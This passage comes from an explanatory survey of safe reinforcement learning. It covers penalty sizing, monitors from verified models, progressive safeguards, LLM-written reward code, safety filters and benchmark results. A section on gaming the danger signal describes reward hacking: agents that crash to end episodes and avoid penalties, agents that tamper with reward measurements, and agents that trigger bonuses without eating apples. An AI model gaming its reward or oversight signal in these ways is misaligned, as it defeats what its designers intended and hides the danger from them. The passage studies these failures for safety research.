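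In the lab example with β = 100, touching the sample adds a penalty of 47 and washing gives back 47, so doing both leaves the robot's total penalty unchanged. During training, however, the agent has to learn from these large swings, and a small error in its estimate of either one can hide a difference of 5 in task reward.

Learned scores add a second source of instability. As the agent becomes safer, violations take longer to occur, T(q) rises and the score of "Contaminated" falls. Quint and colleagues' program updates the scores only between episodes, so the amounts still cancel within each one. But the agent's estimates still reflect the old scores after each update, so it has to adjust them.

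A shaping scheme that isn't potential-based can also change the best policy, and a drop in performance alone doesn't show whether this has happened. On a small problem, the designer can check by calculating the best policy with and without the shaping term.

### Rewards from verified models

A written rule can also include a prediction. Qian and Mitsch's *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning* starts with a *hybrid system*, a mathematical model that combines separate decisions, such as when to brake, with continuous motion. A theorem prover checks that every behaviour the model permits is safe, then produces a *monitor*, a formula that checks whether the agent's chosen action fits the model.

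Qian and Mitsch replace an ordinary monitor's "true" or "false" with a number that measures how far the action is from breaking the rule. A condition of the form x ≥ 0 has the value x. If two inequalities must both hold, the monitor takes the smaller of their values, and if either is enough, it takes the larger. Equalities need separate treatment because an equation that holds always has a value of zero, which would hide changes in the other conditions.

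For the car approaching a pedestrian at a distance d, the safety condition is d − v²/10 ≥ 0, where v²/10 is the stopping distance at speed v. At 20 metres per second, d − v²/10 is 20 when the pedestrian is 60 metres ahead and −10 at 30 metres. The car therefore incurs the penalty as soon as it can no longer stop in time, before the collision. Massiani and colleagues recommend this early penalty, which is possible here because the designer has a model of the brakes.

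In its basic form, the method gives the agent only its task reward when the monitor passes and adds the negative monitor value to that reward when the monitor fails. Qian and Mitsch leave out positive monitor values because rewarding the agent for a large safety margin could make it too cautious to get anything done.

The penalty can still be too small to deter a forbidden action. If the action earns 20 in task reward and has a monitor value of −10, the agent still gains 10. The penalty also depends on the choice of units. If the car also has to stay below 25 metres per second, the monitor compares a margin in metres with one in metres per second and uses the smaller number. Recording the distance in kilometres instead of metres could then change which condition determines the penalty.

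Qian and Mitsch therefore let the designer rescale the values without changing their sign. For a "strong penalty", they suggest cubing negative values. This turns −2 into −8 but −0.5 into −0.125, so it weakens the penalty for small violations. To penalize every violation heavily, a designer would also have to add a fixed penalty.

The proof applies to the model and the rule, not to the trained agent. If the real car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The monitor would still classify a distance of 45 metres as safe, although the car could no longer avoid a collision. Qian and Mitsch demonstrate their method on a standard simulation of a vehicle's speed control.

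### Progressive Safeguards

Strict rules keep an agent safe, but they can prevent it from discovering useful behaviour. Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues address this in *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by training the agent on a series of state machines, which they call safeguards.

Their first test was a grid based on the game Minecraft, with lava and hostile creatures called creepers. The first safeguards prohibit all contact with either. A later one permits contact with lava after the agent has taken wood to a workbench, where it could build a bridge, for example. The last also permits contact with creepers after the agent has collected wood and iron and visited a smithing table, where it could make a sword.

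When a machine enters a state from which the agent can no longer satisfy the rule, the program replaces the task reward with a penalty. Each time the agent reaches a new machine state, it starts from the values it learned in earlier ones. If it learned that stepping into lava was worth −50 before it had wood, it keeps that estimate after getting wood and has to discover that lava is now safe to cross. This makes the agent cautious by default, but it sometimes avoids moves that are safe.

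Omi and colleagues compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning, intrinsic fear and an agent trained only on the final safeguard, averaging results over ten runs. On the Minecraft grid, their progressive agent earned about as much reward as the ordinary agent. It had fewer violations, explored more and earned more reward than the agent with only the final safeguard. The ordinary and intrinsic-fear agents had far more violations than the other two.

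The second test used ViZDoom, a shooting game in which the agent sees only the screen. Crossing lava required a shield, and opening the door to an enemy required both a shield and a weapon. The progressive agent again matched the ordinary agent's reward and had the fewest violations of all the methods. The comparison with the final safeguard is the most informative because both agents had the same final rule but reached it differently. It suggests that the order of the rules helped, at least in these two games.

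The paper also claims that any penalty worse than the task reward makes the best policy as safe as possible. The proof assumes that the task reward is constant and violations are immediate, so it doesn't cover most real tasks. Suppose a safe agent earns 0 at every step. Another agent earns 10 once by making a violation unavoidable, and then receives −0.5 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second agent's return is 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, so the unsafe policy is better even though the penalty is lower than every task reward. The designer still needs a bound such as the one from Thomas and colleagues. Omi and colleagues found in ViZDoom that a larger penalty considerably reduced violations during training.

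A third experiment trained the language model GPT-2 to identify unsafe network code. An automated judge, following written instructions, gave a reward of 10 for each answer that matched the current rule and −10 for each that did not. The first rule accepted every network address and port, the second required port 8080, and the third also prohibited addresses that accept connections from anywhere. The model made progress when trained on the three rules in order but earned no meaningful reward when trained only on the third.

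The first rule in this sequence treats all code as safe, so a model can earn full reward by always answering "safe". That is harmless while the model is only practising, but using the model at that stage would be dangerous. The Minecraft agent instead starts with the strictest rules and earns exceptions later.

### Reward code written by a language model

Barriers, fields and state machines all require someone to write them. A language model can instead write the reward as program code from a description of the task. Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the origin of the procedure that many later methods use:

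1. A language model reads the task description and the source code of the simulated environment, and writes a batch of possible reward functions.
2. A program trains a separate agent with each one.
3. The program scores the trained agents on a separate measure of task success.
4. The language model receives the best reward function, its score and a record of how each term in the reward changed during training.
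5. The language model writes a revised batch, and the process repeats.

Ma and colleagues used GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 simulated tasks, and these outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks. The tasks mainly tested skills such as running or handling objects, so the result is weak evidence of how well a language model designs penalties for danger. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may write better code.

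Eureka needs access to the environment's source code and a ready-made measure of success. LEARN-Opt, a method from 2025, needs neither, because the language model uses a written description to work out how to measure success. Its reported results are comparable to or better than Eureka's, but the average candidate reward function failed, so it took several attempts to find a good one.

Because of this variation, the number of attempts matters. If one candidate in ten works, a batch of 16 has about an 81 per cent chance of including at least one that works, while a designer who asks for a single reward function and uses it unchecked has a 90 per cent chance of failing. Generating more candidates helps only if the designer can recognise the good ones, and each candidate requires a full training run, just as a penalty guessed by hand does.

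The score used to compare agents affects safety more than the reward code does. Suppose a language model writes two rewards for the lava grid, one with a lava penalty of 2 and one with a penalty of 10. The agent trained on the first walks through the lava and earns a task reward of 46, while the agent trained on the second takes the detour and earns 42. If the program scores agents by task reward alone, it selects the first reward and prompts the language model to improve it. Further rounds can remove the penalty. To prevent this, the designer has to include lava contacts in the score and decide how much each one matters, which is the same problem as choosing the original penalty.

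When the language model writes both the reward and the measure of success, a single mistake can affect both. If it misses a hazard in the description, the reward doesn't penalize the hazard and the score doesn't count it, so the agent may score very well even if it runs into the hazard. A test written without the language model is a better safeguard than another round of revision.

In 2026, researchers extended the approach to *offline learning*, in which the agent learns from recorded data without acting in the environment. The language model writes a conservative cost function that treats doubtful cases as dangerous. This makes sense because an offline agent has no accidents during training that could reveal a missed hazard, and the language model can't use new agents' failures to improve the cost function.

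An overly cautious cost function can also hurt performance. Suppose a delivery robot is safe if it stays at least half a metre from people, and 700 of 1,000 recorded trips meet this standard. If the cost function requires a full metre, perhaps only 200 trips qualify, which leaves the agent fewer acceptable examples to learn from. It may then fail at deliveries that were made safely in the recordings.

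A conservative instruction also doesn't protect against ordinary programming errors. If the language model writes a minimum distance of 1 for a robot that records distances in centimetres, the cost function permits the robot to pass one centimetre from a person. The designer can catch some of these mistakes by running the function on recordings of known accidents and near misses before training. A function that gives a low cost to a recorded collision needs correcting.

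## Harm done while learning, and hazards nobody listed

An agent can cause many accidents in training and still end up with a safe policy. Suppose agent A touches lava 500 times in training and never afterwards, while agent B touches it 5 times in training and then once in every 1,000 episodes of use. A is the safer agent if both trained in a simulator, but if both trained in the real world, B causes less total harm for the first 495,000 episodes of use.

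The penalty bounds in earlier sections concern the best policy. They do not limit the number of accidents before the agent finds it.

### Does learning from a penalty require an accident?

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) argue that a penalty cannot keep an agent safe early in training. An agent that starts with a random policy has to enter unsafe states often enough for the penalty to spread back to earlier decisions. If it stores a separate value for each state and action, it also learns nothing about one lava cell from touching another. An agent that avoids accidents throughout training by luck learns nothing about the danger.

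The argument assumes that the penalty applies only inside unsafe states. Hao's robot arm, however, lost reward whenever it came within 80 mm of a pillar, so it could learn to keep its distance without touching one. This makes accidents avoidable in principle, but a random move can still take an inexperienced agent through the warning zone and into the hazard.

The argument also assumes that the agent starts with no information about the danger. A designer can provide some by giving the agent low starting values beside the lava or, like Sanchez and colleagues, by training part of it beforehand on recorded examples, but then somebody has to know where the danger is.

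Finally, the agent must encounter the penalty in the real environment, and the actions it chooses must take effect there. A learned simulator lets the agent have its accidents in simulation instead, and a program that corrects its actions can prevent accidents entirely.

### Accidents in imagination

The penalty bound from Thomas and colleagues is part of an algorithm called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), which works as follows:

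1. The agent collects some data by acting at random, then continues with its current policy.
2. The program trains several neural networks on all the data so far. Each network predicts the next state and the reward.
3. The program recalculates the penalty C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far.
4. Starting from states the agent has really visited, the program simulates ten steps of the current policy, picking one of the networks at random for each step.
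5. The agent learns from a mixture of 10 per cent real and 90 per cent imagined steps. The value of any unsafe state is −C/(1 − γ), as if the agent paid C forever.

The program checks both real and predicted states against the designer's definition of an unsafe state, so a predicted fall lowers the agent's value estimates just as a real fall would.

A simulation can be too short to show a collision while the car can still avoid it. If the car approaching a pedestrian makes ten decisions a second, a ten-step simulation covers one second. At a constant speed of v metres per second, the car travels v metres in that time but needs v²/10 metres to stop. Above 10 metres per second, the stopping distance is longer than the distance simulated. The simulation then reaches the pedestrian only if it starts from a state in which the car can no longer stop in time, and the real car must have been in that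 state. The network might apply what it learned at low speeds to high ones, but nothing guarantees this. Longer simulations would solve the problem if the predictions were perfect, but in practice each prediction builds on the errors of the one before.

Thomas and colleagues prove a safety result for a more cautious version of the method. In this version, the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent assumes the worst of them. If at least one action has a value of r_min/(1 − γ) or more, the action with the highest value is safe. Far from familiar states, the set may be so large that no action meets this condition. Thomas and colleagues found that assuming the worst was too conservative and harmed exploration, so the algorithm they tested averages over the networks instead, and the proof doesn't cover it.

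The researchers tested SMBPO on four simulated robots, with five runs each. Three had to run without falling over, and the fourth had to run without its head touching the ground. The researchers removed the usual reward for staying upright so that the task reward would not already encourage safety. SMBPO earned at least as much reward as four safe learning methods that had no simulator, with a fraction of their violations. With the penalty C set to 0, it learned about as quickly but had more violations, so the penalty prevented some violations that the simulator alone did not. The paper plots the violations but doesn't state totals. The plots include real accidents, so SMBPO reduces the harm done in training but does not eliminate it.

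### People label imagined behaviour

SMBPO needs a function that recognises unsafe states. ReQueST, introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), relies on a person instead. It first trains a model of the environment, then generates imagined sequences of states, and the person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and a planning program uses the predictions to choose actions.

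The method generates four kinds of sequence:

- sequences on which the networks disagree most, because a label there is likely to change their predictions;
- sequences with the highest predicted reward, which can reveal behaviour that the networks wrongly consider good;
- sequences with the lowest predicted reward, which add examples of danger to the training data;
- sequences that differ most from those the person has already labelled.

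In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map while avoiding a trap. During training it started in the corner near the goal, so it rarely came near the trap. It was then tested from the corner near the trap. Two comparison methods used labels only for states the agent had visited. They never learned to recognise any of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

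The researchers designed this test to favour imagined examples. They also switched off the term that keeps imagined sequences realistic, so ReQueST could query any point on the map, including points the agent couldn't reach. A program supplied labels from the true reward without error. In a car-racing game with images as states, ReQueST also beat the comparison methods, but it worked best when the sequences had to be realistic.

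ReQueST also has the designer assign a fixed reward to each label, and so decide how much danger is acceptable. If "good" is worth 1, "neutral" 0 and "unsafe" −10, a step with a 95 per cent chance of being good and a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe has an expected reward of 0.45. If "unsafe" is worth −20, the same step has an expected reward of −0.05.

Reddy and colleagues trained the environment model on random behaviour, which can include accidents. They say the designer can reuse one model for many tasks, or train it on safe demonstrations instead.

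Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the second option with real people. The agent saw a simulated arena through a camera and had to eat three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, and a neural network learned to predict the video from their actions. Contractors then spent another 10 hours watching clips generated by the network and drawing a curve to rate each moment, with negative values near the edge.

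The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. Over all of training, there were 3 to 20 times fewer falls than with a standard algorithm that learned by trial and error. Most of the remaining falls were contractors' mistakes while exploring. The standard algorithm received −1 for each fall, and it failed to learn the task when the researchers tried penalties of −5 and −10.

One comparison suggests that an agent can learn to avoid accidents without having any. Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall, trained a new environment model and collected new curves for it. The agent was about as safe as before, although neither it nor its model had been trained on a fall. This worked because the contractors already knew what a cliff was, so they could recognise the approach to the edge and mark it as bad. It took 170 hours of their time for one small arena.

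### Correcting actions instead of penalising them

Dalal and colleagues leave the policy free to propose any action and add a *safety layer* that corrects it. The layer uses a number c that measures danger, such as a temperature or a position, and must stay below a limit L. A neural network g estimates how strongly each action a changes that number:

c(next) ≈ c(now) + g · a

If the predicted value exceeds the limit L, the layer makes the smallest change to the action that brings the value back to L. Suppose a ball is at position 0.8, L is 0.9 and g is 0.1. A proposed velocity of 2 would take the ball to 1.0, so the layer reduces the velocity to 1. With one limit at a time, the correction takes a few lines of arithmetic.

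The researchers compared the layer with reward shaping on four simulated tasks. In two, a ball had to follow a target without leaving a line or a cube. In the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. The shaped agents received a penalty in a strip along the boundary, −1 for the ball and −1,000 for the spaceship. The researchers tried six strip widths on each task and kept the best. After each training episode, they ran a test episode and recorded whether the agent broke a limit.

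No test episode ended in a violation with the safety layer, in any of the ten runs on any task, whereas a significant share did with shaping, whatever the width. The best width varied between tasks without a clear pattern. Shaping improved the ball's performance but worsened the spaceship's, while agents with the safety layer learned fastest on all four tasks.

This is strong evidence that the layer works on these tasks, but the comparison with shaping has gaps. The researchers varied the width of the strip but not the size of the penalty. The layer also had an advantage because g had already learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Those episodes ended whenever the agent broke a limit, and the results do not count them. Dalal and colleagues point out that many real systems have existing logs and a backup controller that takes over near the limit. Without either, someone has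 to accept the risk of collecting the data.

Looking one step ahead is also not enough for many dangers. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and makes ten decisions a second needs 40 metres to stop, but if the layer measured only the distance to the pedestrian, the car would start to brake about 2 metres away. If the layer instead subtracted the stopping distance from that distance, like the monitor in the previous section, looking one step ahead would be enough with a small margin. For the ball and the spaceship, the researchers set the limits slightly inside the real boundaries to leave room for such delays.

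### Penalties for being corrected

The Space Invaders results from Quint and colleagues suggest that an agent whose actions are always corrected may never learn to propose safe ones. A penalty for each correction gives the agent an incentive to propose safe actions, and it is applied before anything has gone wrong.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested this on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. Their filter used a model of the drone to check, 20 steps ahead, that it could still reach a state from which a backup controller would keep it safe. If it could not, the filter made a small correction. The reward became:

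r − α × (size of the correction)²

The filter also ensured that every training episode started from a state in which the drone could stay safe. The table compares this approach with ordinary training, in which the agent received a fixed penalty for each step that broke a limit. The highest possible return is 250.

| Training | Steps that broke a limit in training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
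|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalty | 82.8% | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Ordinary, penalty 0.1 | 67.0% | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Ordinary, penalty 1 | 74.5% | 199.1 | 206.8 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 0.23% | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 0.22% | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 0.22% | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 0.22% | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The filter almost eliminated violations in training, whatever the value of α. The ordinary agents did badly partly because the figure of eight ran slightly outside the permitted area, so the task rewarded them for crossing the limit. A penalty above 1 stopped these agents from learning.

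When the filter was removed, an agent trained with a small correction penalty weight α could hardly fly because it had come to depend so heavily on the filter. With α = 10, the agent earned the same return without the filter but still broke limits, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise keeping the filter in use. Those violations may be partly due to the squared penalty. With α = 1, a correction of 1 lowers the reward by 1, but a correction of 0.1 lowers it by only 0.01, so the agent loses little reward by relying slightly on the filter.

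The filter made each training step about five times slower, although the agent needed fewer steps. It also relied on a good model of the drone and an assumed limit on the model's errors. The safety guarantee does not hold when an error exceeds that limit. For flights with a real drone, the researchers set the limit at 0.052, although the largest measured error was 0.127, because they regarded the largest errors as outliers. The agents in those flights had trained in simulation, so the experiment doesn't test whether a filter makes it safe to train on a real drone from the start.

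### A filter that avoids the unfamiliar

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* presents Dyna-SAuR, a system that learns both the model and the filter. Several networks predict how the environment will respond, and the system treats any situation where their predictions differ too much as unsafe. It trains the filter entirely in simulation. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays in safe and familiar territory and, with the published settings, a penalty of 100 when the agent leaves. A further term discourages the filter from blocking more actions than necessary.

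The agent then explores the real environment with the filter in place and, as in the drone experiment, loses reward when the filter corrects it. The new data makes more of the environment familiar, so the next filter can allow more actions.

The researchers tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart that had to carry a balanced pole almost to the end of its track, and on a two-legged walking robot. With the cart, it failed at most once in each of ten runs. On both tasks, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than a Lagrangian method, an earlier learned filter, and a method with a simulator but no safety mechanism. It performed better than the Lagrangian method and the earlier filter with the cart, and about as well as the Lagrangian method with the walker.

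These counts leave out the data needed for the first model, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. The researchers collected this data without safety constraints, using controllers that could already balance, but with added noise and every second action replaced by a random one. The walker's 4 million steps equal 100 of the system's later training rounds. The other methods had the same number of uncounted steps, so the comparison between methods is fair, but it does not show the total harm of learning from scratch. The initial data could also come from existing logs.

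SMBPO, the safety layer and Dyna-SAuR all move part of the risk to a stage before the main training. This helps if the data for that stage already exists or careful people can collect it. If the agent has to collect it by acting at random on a real machine, the accidents may happen earlier instead.

### Hazards missing from the list

All these methods need somebody to recognise the danger and specify it through a function, a limit or a label. Dyna-SAuR comes closest to handling an unlisted hazard, because it avoids any situation where its networks can't predict what will happen next. But once they can predict how a robot moves across a wet floor, the filter will allow the robot to go there, even if the floor is wet because of a chemical spill.

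Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, address uncertainty about what the designer wants. Their agent treats the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. The key assumption, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) puts it, is that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. The agent then uses Bayes' rule:

P(intended | stated) ∝ P(stated | intended) × P(intended)

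Suppose a designer writes a reward of +50 for the goal and −1 per step for a version of the example grid without lava. The agent can be fairly sure that the goal is good, because otherwise the stated reward would have produced bad behaviour in training. Any value for lava would have led to the same behaviour on a map that has none, so the probabilities the agent assigns to lava's possible values don't change.

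Suppose the agent starts by assigning equal probability to lava being worth −50, 0 or +50. On the grid with lava, the straight walk returns 46 plus the value of lava, and the detour returns 42. Lava is worth 0 on average, so an agent that maximises expected return still walks through it. An agent that considers the worst case scores the straight walk at 46 − 50 = −4 and takes the detour. The agent therefore avoids the lava only if it is both uncertain about the lava's value and averse to risk.

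In the small grid experiments from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent avoided lava that the designer had forgotten to penalise, even when it had no direct indicator of lava and had to rely on other terrain features. It did less well when a classifier first assigned each cell to a known type, partly because its reasoning then relied on those classifications. If lava has the same features as safe ground, the method gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

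The starting probabilities also set a penalty implicitly. If the designer assumes lava is worth between −3 and +3, the worst case for the straight walk is 43, and the agent walks through the lava. To prevent this, the range has to extend below −4, the threshold for an ordinary lava penalty on this grid.

### Can caution paralyse the agent?

An obvious objection to planning for the worst case is that most unfamiliar things in the real world are harmless. If every route crosses something unfamiliar and there is no penalty for waiting, an agent that plans this way will never move. If waiting is penalized, treating everything unfamiliar as dangerous can even cause harm. Suppose the detour crosses a harmless puddle, and the agent has as little information about puddles as about lava. The detour's worst case is 42 − 50 = −8, which is lower than the −4 for the straight walk, so the agent walks through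 the lava.

Milder forms of this problem have occurred with related methods. Thomas and colleagues abandoned worst-case predictions because the predictions harmed exploration. With Dyna-SAuR, the walker's performance soon levelled off, and the researchers suspect that the set of states familiar to it grew too slowly.

One response is to make the agent less pessimistic. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several options, including judging the worst case for each state or for a whole route, and comparing rewards with those of a known reference point. The agent could also subtract k times the standard deviation from the average return. For the three possible values of lava, the standard deviation is about 40.8, so the agent takes the detour when k is above about 0.1. A smaller k makes the agent less cautious, but choosing k is much like choosing a penalty by hand.

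Another reply is that the agent can ask a person. ReQueST already seeks labels where its networks disagree, and a single answer about puddles would make the detour attractive again. This works if someone is available and the agent can wait safely, as a stationary delivery robot can but a car on a motorway usually cannot. I find this the more convincing reply for slow tasks because an answer removes the uncertainty, whereas a smaller k only ignores more of it.

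### Gaming the danger signal

An agent can also reduce its penalties without reducing the danger. The simplest way is to end the episode, as the robot arms in Hao's early runs did by colliding every time. The spaceship in the safety layer experiment may have had the same incentive. It lost 1,000 for each step near a wall, and touching the wall ended the episode. A ship two steps from the wall and six steps from the edge of the penalty strip would lose about 2,000 by crashing and 6,000 by flying to safety. Reaching the target afterwards would add only 1,000. Dalal and colleagues were surprised that shaping made the spaceship perform worse. This incentive could partly explain the result, but they did not test for it.

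SMBPO removes the incentive to crash by treating a crash as a permanent state in which the agent is penalized at every step. If the spaceship had continued to lose 1,000 in reward per step after a crash, its total discounted loss would have been about 100,000 at the experiment's discount factor of 0.99.

A different problem arises when the agent can influence the measurement. In experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, some cells looked like the target to one of the sensors but were not. An agent that took the stated reward literally tended to go to these cells, while an agent that treated it as evidence visited them less often. The caution that protects against lava the designer forgot also helps here, because the sensors give conflicting readings for these cells.

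Rahtz and colleagues built a second arena to study tampering. The agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks, so an agent that bumped into a block would change its own reward. They counted any contact with the blocks as unsafe, and contractors marked the approach to a block as bad, as they did with the edge of the cliff.

Their apple task also shows how a signal can reward the wrong behaviour. The contractors' curves rose as the agent approached an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand next to one and never eat it. The researchers therefore added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward was high and then dropped sharply within 15 steps, which normally meant that the agent had eaten the apple. In principle, an agent could also trigger the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning away. The reward network could miss danger too, because it judged one camera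 image at a time and the edge might have been out of view when an agent reversed towards it.

ReQueST can catch some of these errors before the agent acts, because it shows people the behaviour with the highest predicted reward. In the navigation test, the comparison methods wrongly learned that continuing past the goal towards the trap was good, while ReQueST rarely classified neutral or unsafe states as good. But this check covers only behaviour that the environment model can simulate and the person can recognise as bad. For example, someone watching the reversing agent through its own camera may not see the edge either.

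## What safety costs in task performance

A safer agent often earns less task reward, but safety may account for only part of the difference. The rest can come from training that was too short or ended at a policy worse than the best safe one.

### The frontier between return and failure

Suppose we plot every possible policy by its failure rate and expected return. One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well on both measures and better on one. The *frontier* contains the policies that no other policy dominates. Starting from a policy on the frontier, a designer can improve either measure only by worsening the other.

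On the lava grid, the straight walk always fails and earns 46, while the detour never fails and earns 42. Staying in the starting corner never fails either, but it earns −100, so the detour dominates it. The agent can also choose between the two routes at random at the start of each episode. With equal odds, it fails half the time and earns 44 on average, and other odds give the other points on the straight line between the two routes. No policy earns more on average at the same failure rate, so this line is the whole frontier.

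The return rises by 4 as the failure rate goes from 0 to 1, so the slope of the line equals the threshold penalty from the first section. When a designer raises the penalty past 4, an agent that learns perfectly switches directly from the unsafe end of the line to the safe end.

### Three costs

| Cost | Example on the lava grid | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Return given up by the best safe policy | The detour returns 42 instead of 46 | 4 |
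| Extra training time | With a penalty, the agent needs 3,000 episodes to learn its best route instead of 1,000 | 2,000 episodes |
| Return lost because learning stops at a poor policy | The agent stays in the corner and earns −100 instead of 42 | 142 |

The agent in the corner earns a return 146 lower than that of an agent trained without a penalty. Safety requires a loss of only 4, and a better training method could recover the other 142. The last two kinds of loss can be hard to tell apart, because an agent that is stuck when training ends might have found the detour after another million steps.

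In a large environment, nobody knows the return of the best safe policy, so researchers cannot directly measure how much return an agent must give up to be safe. They can still put an upper limit on that amount by comparing agents. If a second agent is at least as safe as the first and earns a higher return, the first agent did not have to give up the difference to be safe.

The first cost is zero when a policy with the highest possible return already meets the safety requirement. For example, if the lava were in the top row of the grid, the straight walk would return 46 without touching it. Even then, the other two costs can remain. In the invisible-path experiment by Malegaonkar and colleagues, a tiny penalty left the best policy unchanged but reduced the success rate to zero.

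Some loss of return is often unavoidable when every route carries some risk. Suppose the ground is slippery, the best route to the goal returns 42 on average with a 1 per cent chance of ending in lava, and no other route is safer. If the designer permits no failures, the agent has to stay at the start and earn −100, a loss of 142. If the designer permits a failure rate of 1 per cent, the agent can always take the best route and loses nothing. At a limit of 0.5 per cent, it can set out in half of its episodes, for an average return of −29. The loss depends heavily on the limit, so a figure for the loss means little unless the limit is stated too.

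### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

The 2019 Safety Gym benchmark compared two ordinary algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both and with CPO. Ray and colleagues included the ordinary agents to check that the 18 environments with unsafe elements involved a real trade-off between reward and safety. These agents often behaved unsafely while pursuing reward. OpenAI also reported that the Lagrangian methods did better than CPO, which contradicted earlier results.

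The benchmark did not include an agent with a fixed penalty, so it could not show how much the automatic adjustment helped. Ray and colleagues concluded that the field needed stronger or better-tuned algorithms. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) quotes this conclusion when explaining that the weight on cost can be hard to tune.

In a recent and much stricter comparison, *SB-TRPO* tested 11 methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 0 and five runs of 20 million steps each. The table gives results for the harder version of the task in which the Point robot drives to a goal. CUP and FOCOPS are other methods that try to keep cost within a limit.

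| Method | Return | Average cost | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| RCPO | 0.0 | 12 | 85% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |

Each method in the table is safer than the one above it and has a lower return, but CPO's low return must come from poor learning rather than a tradeoff with safety. A robot that never moved would have a return of 0, because the reward comes from progress towards the goal, and it would probably touch nothing. It would therefore be at least as safe as CPO with a higher return, and it would at least match RCPO on both measures.

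SB-TRPO has the most useful balance of safety and performance here, although it still breaks the limit in about a third of its episodes. It also has an advantage only in some tasks. In a task where a hopping robot had to stay below a speed limit, SB-TRPO, CPO and FOCOPS were all safe in practically every episode. Their rewards were 860, 880 and 970 respectively, but these differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

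A cost limit of 0 is awkward for the Lagrangian methods because the measured cost can never be below 0, so the multiplier can never fall. If the multiplier starts too low, the agent can remain unsafe for a long time, and if it starts too high, the agent stays too cautious.

### A sweep over penalties in SafeLife

SafeLife is a set of grid tasks based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die according to fixed rules. The agent should complete its task without disturbing unrelated patterns. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained on three of these tasks with a range of penalties for such side effects.

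In the first task, the agent had to create patterns in marked squares. Some agents earned a moderately high reward and others caused few side effects, but none did both. The researchers combined the results into one score:

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores 0, and every trained agent scored below that. The weights make a negative score easy to get. An agent with the full reward of 1 and an episode of 500 steps gets 87.5 points for reward and episode length, but its total is negative if its side effects exceed about 0.44.

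The second task, removing patterns, was easier, and most agents scored well. The size of the penalty made little difference until it reached about 0.35. Above that, task performance fell quickly, and side effects soon dropped to near zero as the agents gave up the task. At some penalties in between, performance had already fallen but safety had not yet improved.

A perfect learner on the lava grid also switches behaviour suddenly, so a sudden change is not surprising. But a perfect learner would not lose reward without becoming safer. Suppose one agent has a reward of 10 and side effects of 20, and a second agent, trained with a penalty of 0.4 per unit of side effects, has a reward of 6 and the same side effects. Under the second agent's penalty, the first agent scores 10 − 8 = 2 and the second scores 6 − 8 = −2, so the second agent has failed to find the best policy for its own reward. The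 same argument applies to the SafeLife agents if the penalty in training measured the same side effects as the final evaluation.

In the third task, the agent had to reach an exit and could go through fragile green patterns or yellow ones that soon recover from any disturbance. The researchers varied the penalty and the discount factor. Larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but these remained substantial, and no agent reliably learned to prefer the yellow patterns. The agents apparently did not learn to tell the two kinds apart, even with larger penalties.

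### Penalties of 1 and 1,000

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) compares its method, PS2-RL, with two fixed-penalty baselines. In one task, a simulated vehicle had to follow a winding curve without leaving its lane. In the other, a simulated drone had to fly a vertical loop without rising above 3 metres. Each reference path deliberately broke its task's limit, so tracking it perfectly would be unsafe.

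The penalty agents used soft actor-critic and lost either 1 or 1,000 units of reward for each step outside the safe region. PS2-RL first trains a backup policy that can return the system to a small region where a simple controller is known to keep it safe. It then trains the main policy and replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that still lets the backup policy recover.

| Method | Vehicle: error | Safe episodes | Worst violation | Drone: error | Safe episodes | Worst violation |
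|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 8.12 m | 1.00 m | 47.3% | 0.62 m |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 1.11 m | 100% | 0 | 1.14 m | 99.9% | 0.004 m |
| Lagrangian soft actor-critic | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.03 m | 1.94 m | 58.6% | 1.79 m |
| CPO | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 76.94 m | 10.62 m | 70.0% | 2.41 m |
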